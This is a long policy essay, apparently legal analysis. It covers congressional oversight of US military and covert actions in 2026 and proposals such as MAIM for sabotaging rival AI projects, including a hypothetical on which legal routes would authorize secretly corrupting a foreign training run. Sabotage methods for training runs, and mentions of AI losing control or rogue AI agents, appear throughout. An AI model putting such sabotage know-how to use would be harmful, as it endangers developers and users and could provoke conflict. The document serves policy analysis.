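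### The capture of Maduro

On January 3, 2026, American forces bombed targets across Venezuela, seized Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas, and took them to New York to face drug and weapons charges. Scripps News reported that the administration called this a law enforcement action with military help. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican who had publicly questioned the operation's legality, accepted this argument after a phone call from Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Semafor noted that he changed his mind in less than two hours. Lee said the strikes had protected the people executing an arrest warrant and so probably fell within the president's constitutional power to defend American personnel from attack.

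The argument is weak, since the arresting officers were in danger only because the president had sent them. If it were enough, an indictment could justify an attack on almost any country whose leader American prosecutors had charged. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the strikes "clearly illegal" in an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *Top Republicans praise Venezuela operation as some lawmakers question legal authority* (2026). He said the Constitution requires a vote of Congress except in cases of imminent self-defense.

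The Gang of Eight heard nothing beforehand, according to a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. Rubio said the administration had called members "immediately after" the raid. It briefed the Gang of Eight two days later and the full Senate and House two days after that. Because the troops went in to capture a specific person outside a declared war zone, the law also seems to have required written notice to the defense committees within 48 hours.

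Trump explained that "Congress has a tendency to leak". Rubio said the troops had waited night after night for the right conditions, and that he could not call members to say "We may do this at some point in the next 15 days" (The Washington Times, 2026). Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, later pointed out at a hearing that the troops had rehearsed the raid for months. Rubio replied that the raid had become a real option only in late December, when negotiations with Maduro failed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was 'trigger-based operation'*. He added that a Pentagon contractor had leaked the plan, and that people could have died if anyone had published it.

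A raid on a guarded president depends on surprise, but the leak Rubio described came from the executive branch, not from Congress. President Obama briefed the Gang of Eight before the bin Laden raid, which needed just as much surprise, although he ran that raid under the CIA's authority and so had to notify them. Seven weeks after the Maduro raid, Rubio gave the Gang of Eight the kind of conditional warning about Iran that he had called impossible for Venezuela.

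The Examiner also reported that a cyberattack had preceded the raid, but quoted no official about it and did not identify the target. If the military carried out the cyberattack, no finding was needed even under Congress's 1991 explanation, because the attack supported an operation that the government announced the same day. The secretary of defense might still have had to notify the defense committees separately under the rule on sensitive cyber operations.

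### What the leaders heard before the Iran war

On Tuesday, February 24, Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight on Iran for about an hour. Gringlas (2026) reported in *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* that Rubio phoned the group before Saturday's strikes and reached seven of the eight members. The armed services committees were told only after the strikes had begun.

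Telling congressional leaders early does not seem to have made the attack much less of a surprise, since the strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within two days. But there was less to keep secret than in Caracas, because the United States had publicly sent a second aircraft carrier to the region and Trump had been threatening to attack.

The briefing may have omitted that the aims had grown to include Iran's leadership. According to a *New York Times* report summarized by the news site Hvylya, Rubio and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, discussed the intelligence, the possible timing and a way for Iran to avoid an attack by giving up uranium enrichment, but did not mention the wider aims. On the first day of the war, Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. If this secondhand account is right, the leaders had four days to object, but they had been told about a more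 limited war than the one he started.

No public account shows that the briefing changed the plan. After it, Schumer asked the administration to "make its case" to the country. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said after the strikes began that everything he had heard pointed to "a war of choice with no strategic endgame". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, praised the attack.

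### How the 60-day limit failed to end the war

Trump sent his written report on March 2, so the 60-day limit expired on May 1. That day he wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated", because the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire began on April 7. He therefore saw no need for authorization. He also suggested that requiring him to seek it after 60 days would be "totally unconstitutional".

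Anderson notes that presidents of both parties have similarly argued that a pause stops the clock and the next attack starts a new one. But they mostly used this argument for attacks they could present as separate, and those who wanted to preserve it reported each incident to Congress. Trump's letter went further. American ships had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13, and on April 19 they fired on an Iranian-flagged vessel to disable its engine. After the letter, Iranian forces reportedly attacked American forces more than ten times in two days as the U.S. Navy tried to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Persian Gulf's oil.

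The text of the War Powers Resolution also weakens Trump's case, because it covers situations in which fighting is clearly imminent. A blockade depends on the threat of force, so it is hard to see how that danger had ended. *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*, written by legal scholars and published by Just Security, concluded that the war violated both the 60-day limit and the Constitution.

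Courts have dismissed earlier lawsuits over the limit without deciding whether a president had broken it. Members of Congress who sue usually fail because the injury is to Congress as a whole, not to them personally. Anderson thinks service members sent to fight would have a better chance.

### The votes in Congress

The Senate rejected the first resolution against the war on March 4, by 53 to 47, and a similar one failed in the House the next day. Todd Young, a Republican who had supported the resolution on Venezuela in January, warned that the danger would grow "if we limit the President's military options", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Such an argument is most persuasive once American troops are under fire, and Congress as a whole could not vote on the decision to attack before then.

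After more failed attempts, the House voted 215 to 208 on June 3 to direct Trump to remove American forces from hostilities with Iran. The Senate approved the resolution 50 to 48 on June 23. Four Republicans supported it and one Democrat opposed it, according to ABC13 Houston's *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026). Two other Republicans were absent, and if both had voted no, the resolution would have failed on a tie.

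The measure was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president and so cannot be vetoed. The 1973 law requires the president to obey such a resolution, but Anderson explains in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (2026) that this requirement is probably unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about a different statute, the Supreme Court held that Congress can impose new legal duties only through measures presented to the president. A joint resolution would have had the force of law, but Trump could have vetoed it.

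The White House said the vote had "no significance". Anderson disagrees, because presidents defend attacks without authorization partly by citing Congress's long acquiescence, and a formal vote of both chambers is clear evidence against that acquiescence. The vote might also make a court more willing to hear a case. It was the first time both chambers had passed a concurrent resolution directing a president to remove forces from hostilities. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) called it the first time since 1973 that both chambers had given a president that direction, but they had twice done so in joint resolutions under the same law, neither of which survived a veto.

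The war resumed despite the resolution. In July Trump notified Congress that military action had restarted the week before, according to CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*. By his own theory, this started a new 60-day clock, which would have run out in September. That month the Senate rejected another resolution, although it gained one new Republican supporter.

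Congress had more leverage over money. In June the Pentagon was asking for about $80 billion, mostly for the war. Anderson points to a precedent from Trump's first term, when majorities in both chambers passed a resolution on the war in Yemen but could not override his veto. The same coalition later wrote limits on some activities into the annual defense acts, and Trump accepted them because he needed the rest of the legislation.

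### The warnings and the new majorities

Curlee writes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, warned Trump before the war that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, and that Pentagon war games had assumed this for decades. The administration underestimated the risk. Iran closed the strait, and the American military could not reopen it.

It is unclear whether anyone passed this warning on to the Gang of Eight. Neither the War Powers Resolution nor the covert action law requires a president to share dissenting advice with Congress. A member of Congress who hears only the case for an attack may not know which risks to ask about.

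Nearly three in four voters told pollsters that the war was a major factor in their vote in November. Vice President JD Vance said, "The reason we lost is the war."

From January, Democrats will be able to subpoena records and compel officials to testify. In *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list*, McDaniel (2026) names the Iran war as a likely subject of investigation. CBS News reported in *Democrats want to force Trump to end the Iran war* that some Democrats also want to press Trump to end the war, but that their exact plan was unclear.

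Himes, who will chair the House intelligence committee, plans to investigate whether the administration fired intelligence officers in retaliation for unwelcome conclusions. The Jerusalem Post reported in *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say* that at least two of those dismissed had worked on an assessment that contradicted White House policy on Venezuela. Himes said there was "absolutely evidence" that analysts now hesitated to write about controversial topics. If he is right, even with earlier notice, members would be judging a secret operation on intelligence that analysts had softened to protect their jobs.

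## Proposals to sabotage rival AI projects

American presidents have attacked Iran's nuclear program with both malware and bombs. Since 2025 several strategists have discussed doing the same to a rival's AI projects. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

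### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to try to stop rivals from building superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that if only one state had it, that state might quickly invent weapons that could disarm its rivals, including those with nuclear arsenals. If a state built it and lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Either prospect would give other states strong reasons to stop the project.

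The trigger for an attack would be a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", not ordinary AI development. The clearest example is what the three call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival had a huge fleet of AIs engineering their successors without human researchers.

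*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the proposal, describes attacks ranging from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical damage. An intruder could, for example, slightly corrupt the calculations in a training run, as fast16 did with engineers' simulations, and leave the developers with a weak model and no idea why. At the other extreme, Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects easy targets because data centers give off so much heat that they are hard to bury, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

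MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state instead threatens to sabotage a rival's project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They argue that if every state expects others to sabotage a rush to build superintelligence, the rush will probably fail, so each state does better to slow down and negotiate.

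Supporters of these proposals also want states to make the threat more predictable. Governments would tell each other which activities they would not tolerate, set out responses from mild to severe, and eventually let each other verify what their data centers are doing. The original paper recommends building data centers in remote areas, where a strike would not kill civilians. States should also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival thinks they are preparing to race ahead. This is a lot to ask of governments, because it would leave some of their most valuable property open to attack.

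In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. It is both, because Hendrycks and Khoja predict that states will threaten sabotage whatever anyone advises, and recommend ways to make the threats less dangerous. Even if no government adopts MAIM as a policy, the prediction could come true through separate decisions by officials who each see a reason to attack.

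### Judging how close a rival is

A president asked to approve an attack would first want to know how close the rival was to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that spies could find out. He points out that states can track chips and data centers, but that progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are harder to see. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors.

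Arnold describes two ways the United States could misjudge a rival's AI progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States would then sabotage a harmless project and might provoke retaliation. Or the analysts might miss a powerful new model design until it was too late. Since the second mistake could be irreversible, a frightened government would be tempted to attack on weak evidence. Its rival would know this and might attack first.

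Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that dialogue and verification would reduce the danger. I think they are right about the race. But their reply gives little help to an official who has to judge a particular project before inspections are in place. Arnold notes that some of the AI-assisted verification tools the original paper relies on do not exist yet.

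The threshold is also hard to detect. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which a rival advances by small steps, none of which clearly crosses the line. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. Hendrycks and Khoja exclude research in which AI merely assists people, so an intelligence agency would have to find out how much the humans in a foreign laboratory still contribute, which it could not learn by counting chips.

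Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. This is a reasonable point about deterrence, but a vague line is a problem for authorization because officials who already want to attack can more easily conclude that the rival has crossed it.

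Critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how much time there would be to decide. David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. The 2016 cyberattack on Islamic State propaganda took eight weeks to go from concept to order, so a similar review would be possible on Hendrycks and Khoja's timetable but would finish too late to be useful on Abecassis's.

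### How much time sabotage would buy

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attacker could count on success. The owners of a destroyed data center could rebuild it or move the training to another site, and newer methods may let them spread the training over many sites. Rendall and colleagues are also unsure whether cyberattacks would work.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND argued that a state threatened with attack would lose about as much by giving up its program as it would in the attack, so it may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes. Abecassis similarly argued that sabotage would harm a determined rival too little to deter it.

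Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage can be useful even if the rival keeps going, because the rival would have to divert money and effort from research to defense. They add that if the rival hardened its projects and refused to negotiate despite repeated warnings, other states would have ample evidence of hostile intentions and could consider stronger measures. The first claim is plausible. The second worries me more, because a laboratory also needs good security against criminals and ordinary spies. By this reasoning, a company that fixed its lax security after an attack could make its country look more hostile.

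Even a short delay might matter if the two sides were close. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States, and a setback of that length could decide which country developed advanced AI first. But an attacker that used the delay to race ahead would itself be bidding for dominance, which would give its victim the same grounds for sabotage. An attack on a single laboratory might also achieve little, because by Arnold's count at least a dozen in the United States are developing frontier models.

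A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, defending MAIM, argues that stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a kind of maiming because it reduces the rival's relative lead. Unlike sabotage, theft would leave the rival's project intact, and it would spread a dangerous technology to a second government.

### Whether a secret attack can serve as a warning

Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line and that worse will follow. This works only if the victim realizes it was attacked and works out who did it and why. Covert sabotage often depends on the victim not realizing it was attacked. The planners of Stuxnet, for example, hoped the Iranians would blame bad parts or incompetence. AI developers who blamed a failed training run on a software fault would fix the fault and start again, without learning that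 another government objected to their work.

Wildeford and Delaney make two points close to this objection but do not raise it themselves. They list difficult attribution as one way MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, since advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style. They also warn that a government might mistake a real threat for a bluff.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage can deter a state whether or not anyone can trace the attack. That may be true of the decision to start a project, since a government that expects somebody to wreck a billion-dollar training run may decide not to pay for one. But a government cannot work out from a general fear of sabotage which activity to stop, and their proposed ladder of warnings is supposed to make that clear.

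The attacker could tell the victim privately what it had done, and the operation could still count as covert action under American law. But the attacker would lose some of the benefit, because the victim could look for the way in, close it, and publish the evidence.

Blaming the wrong culprit for an attack could be worse than not knowing who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The exercise did not involve a sabotaged AI project, but a government whose leading laboratory suffered an unexplained failure would have similar suspects and would also have to consider that there had been no attack.

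### The risk of retaliation

A threat of sabotage is credible only if the state making it is willing to accept the consequences. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also sketch an alternative to MAIM in which the United States would harden its projects and commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who sabotaged them. They call this alternative risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

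Most people still see training an AI model as normal business. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either country might take the risk if the rival's best AIs were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja instead describe sabotage as self-defense against an aggressive bid for dominance. They expect opinion to shift as governments understand the stakes. But whether an attack is self-defense depends on the rival's purpose, which again raises the problem of finding out what the rival is doing.

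### Proposals and official silence in 2026

The idea of sabotaging rival AI projects reached mainstream Washington policy debate in the summer of 2026. On August 27, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The report recommends a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might act to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which generally means AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

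This threshold is much looser than the one in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja had already rejected "AGI" as too empty a term to shape a rival's expectations. Stokes acknowledges that AGI may not arrive at a distinct or observable moment, and finds that it is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. The United States could therefore plan to stop something that China was not seriously pursuing and that American analysts might not recognize.

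According to a passage of the report quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI through "physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations", and cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Officials who share this view will find secret sabotage easier to approve than a missile strike.

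At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the NSA and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary. According to 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, the options Stokes discussed ranged from diplomacy and cyber operations to strikes on Chinese data centers, and he acknowledged that such options could lead to full-scale war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called it extremely reckless to attack data centers merely because China might use them for AGI. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat a military strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate against targets including the American mainland.

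None of these people speaks for a government. Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly said that it plans to sabotage AI projects or ruled out doing so. Their silence is weak evidence about their intentions, because governments normally keep their targets and methods secret.

President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In early September Reuters reported preparations for a first formal dialogue on AI safety, with AI-driven cyberattacks among the subjects. States would need a channel of this kind to convey the warnings that MAIM relies on, but it is not publicly known whether either side has raised the sabotage of AI projects in these talks.

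### The question of who approves an attack

None of these authors appears to say who inside a government should approve the sabotage of an AI project. They mostly treat each state as a single person who detects a threat, weighs the risks and acts. Hendrycks and Khoja come closest, arguing that "cyber command does not need much excuse to develop attacks against AI data centers", since preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of its job. This is a fair description of preparation, but it doesn't settle who would decide to use the attacks. Stokes wants agencies to work out what intelligence a decision would require. Arnold mentions in passing that officials might activate sabotage plans "unless they're already automatically activated", in which case nobody would review the evidence at the time.

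The gap is a practical problem for MAIM because measured, escalating warnings work only if someone controls every step. Suppose American diplomats told China that only a fully automated research program would provoke sabotage, and a military unit with delegated authority then corrupted an ordinary training run. If China traced the attack, it would have little reason to believe the diplomats again. In Arnold's example of the stockpiled chips, someone would need to suggest before the attack that China might just be building a cloud service, but no one has proposed who should have that job.

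## Which rules a covert attack on an AI project would meet

A hypothetical case shows how current American law might determine who approves the sabotage of an AI project. Suppose intelligence agencies tell the president that a private laboratory in a nuclear-armed country will finish a training run in 30 days. They expect the resulting model to do AI research without human help. The United States is at peace with the country. Officials propose to alter the run's calculations slightly, so that the model comes out weak and the developers blame themselves.

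These rules are real, although some are public only through press reports. No court or agency has publicly applied them to a training run, so every statement here about what they would require is an inference from their text or those reports.

### Four routes to approval

The president could sign a new finding for the CIA after a recommendation from the National Security Council. The secretary of state could object at that point but could not block the plan.

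The president would normally notify Congress before the sabotage began, but would have a good argument for telling only the Gang of Eight, because the attack could provoke a nuclear-armed country. The other members of the intelligence committees would be entitled to a general description of the finding, but the U.S. Code sets no deadline for providing it. The review after 180 days would come about five months after the run had ended. The president must also keep a record of which members received the finding and when, which could help a later investigation but would not stop the attack.

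None of these steps takes a fixed number of days. Officials could write the finding, collect the recommendation and brief eight people within a day. The emergency rule lets them put the finding in writing up to 48 hours after the decision. They could hardly use that rule with 30 days left, but they could with one day left, so a long debate might end in a hastier approval.

The CIA could instead rely on its reported 2018 cyber finding, if it is still in force and its secret text is broad enough. Agency officials might then approve the sabotage themselves, and the State Department might never hear of it. But exposure could reveal how the CIA got in and badly damage relations with the other country, so the sabotage should count as a significant undertaking, which the president must report like a new finding.

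The statute leaves that judgment to the president, who can't make it unless someone raises the matter. If CIA lawyers treated the sabotage as a familiar kind of operation, it could start immediately without notifying Congress. The agency would still have to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of its covert actions, including significant failures, so the committees should learn of it eventually.

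Cyber Command could carry out the attack if the secretary of defense approved it under authority the president had delegated through NSPM-13. The intelligence committees would receive no finding. The secretary would have to report the plan to the armed services committees within 15 days of approving it, so those committees might not hear about the attack beforehand if it came in the first two weeks. If the president approved the operation personally, the secretary might not have to report the plan, because the requirement covers plans that the secretary approves under delegated authority.

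The Pentagon must notify the defense committees within 48 hours after an attack only if the operation is "sensitive", and a sensitive operation must target a terrorist organization or a country. Pentagon lawyers could argue that a private laboratory is neither. The committees might then have to wait up to three months for the next quarterly briefing.

An ally could also carry out the attack with American help. If the ally acted as a stand-in, the operation would still need a finding, because the statute covers third parties that act "on behalf of the United States". The case is harder if the ally acts on its own initiative. If the NSA knew what the ally intended and gave it a way into the laboratory's network, that help would be a hidden attempt to influence conditions abroad and should have a finding. If the United States only asked the ally to act, it might not need one, because the final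 statute, unlike the version that President George H. W. Bush blocked, does not mention requests.

Sharing intelligence with the ally falls in between. According to DeVine, agencies must tell the intelligence committees about activities they expect to have a major impact on important foreign policy interests, even without a finding. The notice is generally due within 14 days after the agency itself determines that an activity is significant enough to report, so the 14 days might not begin until the run was nearly over.

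The table sets out the inferred requirements for the 30-day case.

| Route | Who approves | Who in Congress is told, and when | Who could object beforehand | Shortest delay the law imposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New CIA finding | The president | The intelligence committees or the Gang of Eight, before the attack; in rare cases afterwards | Members of the National Security Council; the members of Congress who are told | The time to write the finding and give notice, possibly a day |
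| Existing CIA finding | CIA officials, reportedly | As for a new finding if the undertaking is significant; otherwise the intelligence committees, at no fixed time | CIA lawyers; other departments only if somebody consults them | None, or the time to give notice |
| Cyber Command under delegated approval | The secretary of defense | The armed services committees, within 15 days of approval; the defense committees, within 48 hours of a sensitive attack or at the next quarterly briefing | Military lawyers; other agencies, through a secret review process | None |
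| Help to an ally | The president if a finding is needed; otherwise agency heads | The intelligence committees, before the attack if there is a finding; otherwise within 14 days of an agency's decision to report | As for a new finding if there is one; officials of the ally | None for a request or for sharing intelligence |

### Whether a ruined training run crosses the military threshold

The reported limits on what the secretary of defense may approve rule out the use of force, death, destruction and significant economic harm. Corrupting a training run seems at first to fit within those limits, because it kills nobody and breaks no machines. If the developers work out when the corruption began, they can restart from a copy of the model saved before then.

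On the other side of the argument, the attack could cause a large financial loss. A leading training run might cost a billion dollars, and the laboratory would also lose the model's expected sales. Whether this is "significant" depends on a definition that is still secret. A billion dollars could ruin a company but is a tiny share of a large country's economy. "Destruction" is just as unclear. PPD-20 counted the destruction of information as a cyber effect, and by that standard ruining a model's weights could qualify even if the equipment survived.

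The sabotage might also leave the model flawed but usable. If the developers missed the flaw, they might sell the model to hospitals or power companies, and people could die from errors that the United States had planted. Making the training run fail completely would carry less of this risk, but the developers would be more likely to investigate and discover the sabotage.

Officials would have trouble arguing that the run was important enough to attack in secret and also that its loss would do little harm. If they believed the model would give the rival a decisive lead, they would have to count losing that lead as a serious consequence, as the rival surely would. This is a strong reason to leave the decision to the president. However, a lawyer who considered only casualties, broken machines and a large loss to the national economy could conclude that the secretary may decide, and nobody outside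 the executive branch would have to agree with that.

### Whether it counts as a traditional military activity

Staying below the threshold determines only who may approve a military operation. For the Pentagon to avoid needing a presidential finding, the sabotage would also have to fall under section 394, the 2018 provision on secret military cyber operations.

The Pentagon could argue that sabotage belongs to a war plan the secretary has already approved, since the armed forces plan for war with every serious rival and an advanced model could help the rival's forces. Officials could also present it as defense against cyberattacks that the model would later make possible. If lawyers read the words "or as directed by" on their own, an order from the secretary would be enough.

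All of these arguments stretch the law. A training run is not an attack, and if the possibility of later misuse were enough to justify sabotage, the military could sabotage almost any advanced computing project. Secretly spoiling a foreign company's product in peacetime is also much closer to influencing economic conditions abroad, which is part of the definition of covert action, than to anything armed forces have traditionally done.

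The plan would probably have failed the 1991 acknowledgement test. Section 394 has no such test, so the Pentagon's case for going ahead without a finding has improved from poor to arguable. The case would be much weaker if a CIA agent inside the laboratory had to install the code, because Section 394 covers only military operations.

### Legal delay and practical delay

The legal requirements might delay the sabotage by a day or two, but breaking into the laboratory's network could take months or years. The attackers would then have to learn how the laboratory trains its models and write code that does the right amount of damage.

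Testing would also be difficult. Stuxnet's planners could practice on centrifuges of the same design as Iran's, but engineers rehearsing an attack on a training run would need the laboratory's software and many similar chips. A small test might not show how the fault would behave in the full run. Without a test, the engineers would have to guess whether the model would fail, recover or come out dangerously flawed.

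A serious review by several agencies might not fit into 30 days either. A review as long as the one for Operation Glowing Symphony would end almost four weeks after the training run. The CIA's faster procedure might finish in time.

The plan is therefore realistic only if American spies are already inside the network when the 30 days begin. They could have entered without a finding if their purpose was to collect intelligence. The intelligence committees should hear of some such intrusions, because DeVine's list of reportable activities includes those with a significant risk of exposure and those that use collection techniques very different from earlier ones. A committee member could then ask what else the access could be used for, with much more time than the Gang of Eight would have later.

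Using the access for sabotage could also end it. If the developers investigated the failed run and found the hidden code, the United States would lose its source of information about the project. It would then know less about the next run and might never learn whether its estimate of this one had been right.

The 30 days are only an estimate, because developers can extend a training run, end it early or keep training the model afterwards. A deadline can make further checking look irresponsible even when the date is a guess.

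### What the procedures examine and what they leave out

The procedures cover purpose and legality fairly well, because a finding must meet the statute's tests for both. On the military route, officials also rate side effects and the risks of detection and retaliation.

An attack on a training run would require more than a rating of its side effects. The laboratory might rent computers in a third country, which would raise the question disputed in Glowing Symphony of whether to warn the host country. The attackers might also get in through software that American laboratories use, and code that spread further than intended, as Stuxnet did, could damage American projects.

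No public rule requires anyone to show that the intelligence about the project is right, though the whole plan depends on a judgment about what an unfinished model will be able to do. If the analysts are wrong, the United States will have attacked an ordinary business. The National Security Council must forward dissents about the proposed operation, but no public rule requires the finding to set out the evidence, the analysts' confidence in it or their disagreements.

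The intelligence committees could ask for the assessment, but agencies must provide it only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. An agency might cite this clause to withhold the details a member would need to check the claim.

The other omission is the chance that the rival would mistake the sabotage for the start of a war. If its security staff discovered the operation halfway through, they would find hidden American code in a computing center that might also serve the armed forces, and they could not know that the attackers wanted only to weaken one model. If the two countries were already in a military crisis, the rival's leaders might conclude that the United States was disabling their systems before a strike.

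The existing tests cover this danger only indirectly. The covert action statute's test of damage to diplomatic relations fits a leak better than a discovery by the victim. The Pentagon's rating for political retaliation is closer, but under section 395 a high rating only requires notice to Congress within 48 hours, not a higher official's approval. A careful White House would discuss misreading anyway, and the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff would be the obvious ones to raise it, but they might not be consulted if the attack went ahead on the CIA's existing authority.

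### A foreign attack on an American laboratory

None of these rules would apply if another government secretly corrupted a training run in the United States. That government's own procedures would be the only check on the decision, and little is publicly known about China's procedures.

Instructors at Chinese military institutions have written that strategic cyber warfare is a "severe escalation of interstate conflict", to be used only when diplomacy and economic pressure have failed. They want the top civilian leadership, not military commanders, to decide on such attacks. Chen (2022), who drew on these writings in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, concluded that this gave Xi Jinping the final say. Xi heads the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces, and the Communist Party's commissions on cybersecurity and national security.

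In April 2024 China dissolved the force that Chen described and placed its parts directly under the Central Military Commission, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force* (2025). This probably strengthened Xi's formal control by removing a layer of command. Chen's evidence is mostly about what military teachers think should happen in a major conflict, and it does not show how Chinese leaders approve a single act of sabotage in peacetime.

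Corrupting one company's training run also probably would not count as strategic cyber warfare, because the instructors had in mind targets such as electricity, finance and transport. The military's hackers also spied on foreign companies in peacetime, and Chen thought they would need Xi's personal order only for more sensitive missions against political or infrastructure targets. A laboratory that might build superintelligence could be treated as an ordinary company or a sensitive target, depending on how seriously Beijing took the possibility of superintelligence.

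It is less clear which rules apply when civilian agencies or private contractors carry out an operation. China's Ministry of State Security runs cyber espionage through its provincial departments. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, describes a group of contract hackers whose platforms American authorities seized in August 2026. The group worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included both the ministry and the military. The group's intrusions in September 2024 reached laboratories of the US Department of Energy, but Lee's account does not show who chose those targets. *Chinese Cyberspace Operations*, a page from Air University, the US Air Force's center for military education, treats how Chinese leaders assign work to their hackers as an open research question.

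An American president who discovered a corrupted training run therefore could not assume that Xi had ordered it. Chinese leaders would face the same problem, because an American attack could be ordered by the president, by the secretary of defense under delegated authority or by the CIA under an old finding. Either government might mistake a subordinate's decision for a deliberate choice by the other country's leader.

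Suspicion of sabotage would also make an American attack easier to approve. If officials blamed China for a failed training run at an American laboratory, sabotaging a Chinese run in return would fit section 394's clause on defense much better than the unprovoked attack in the invented case.

### Japan's independent approval

Japan grants a narrower power and has a much stricter procedure for using it. Since October 1, 2026, its police and armed forces have been allowed to break into servers that show signs of being used in a cyberattack and delete the harmful programs, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). They normally need an independent commission's approval first.

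The government's explanation of the law, Japan's Cabinet Secretariat's *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), says that the commission has a chair and four other members. The prime minister appoints them with the consent of both houses of parliament. For a server outside Japan, an operation goes through these steps:

1. The National Security Council, a group of senior ministers, discusses how to respond to the attackers.
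2. The police or the defense minister consults the foreign minister, who checks whether international law permits the operation.
3. The commission decides whether to approve it.
4. The police or the Self-Defense Forces act, under the command of the national police chief or the defense minister.
5. The responsible ministers report the operation to the National Security Council.

The council added the first and last steps in its own guidelines, Japan's National Security Council's *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025).

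The commission has to examine facts as well as paperwork. Under the Japanese government's bill, the Cabinet Secretariat's *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律*, it approves a request only if there are grounds to suspect that the computer is involved in an attack, and an urgent need to act because serious harm to people or property is otherwise likely. The request must include the result of the consultation with the foreign minister. In the United States, nobody outside the executive branch has to accept the evidence before a secret attack goes ahead.

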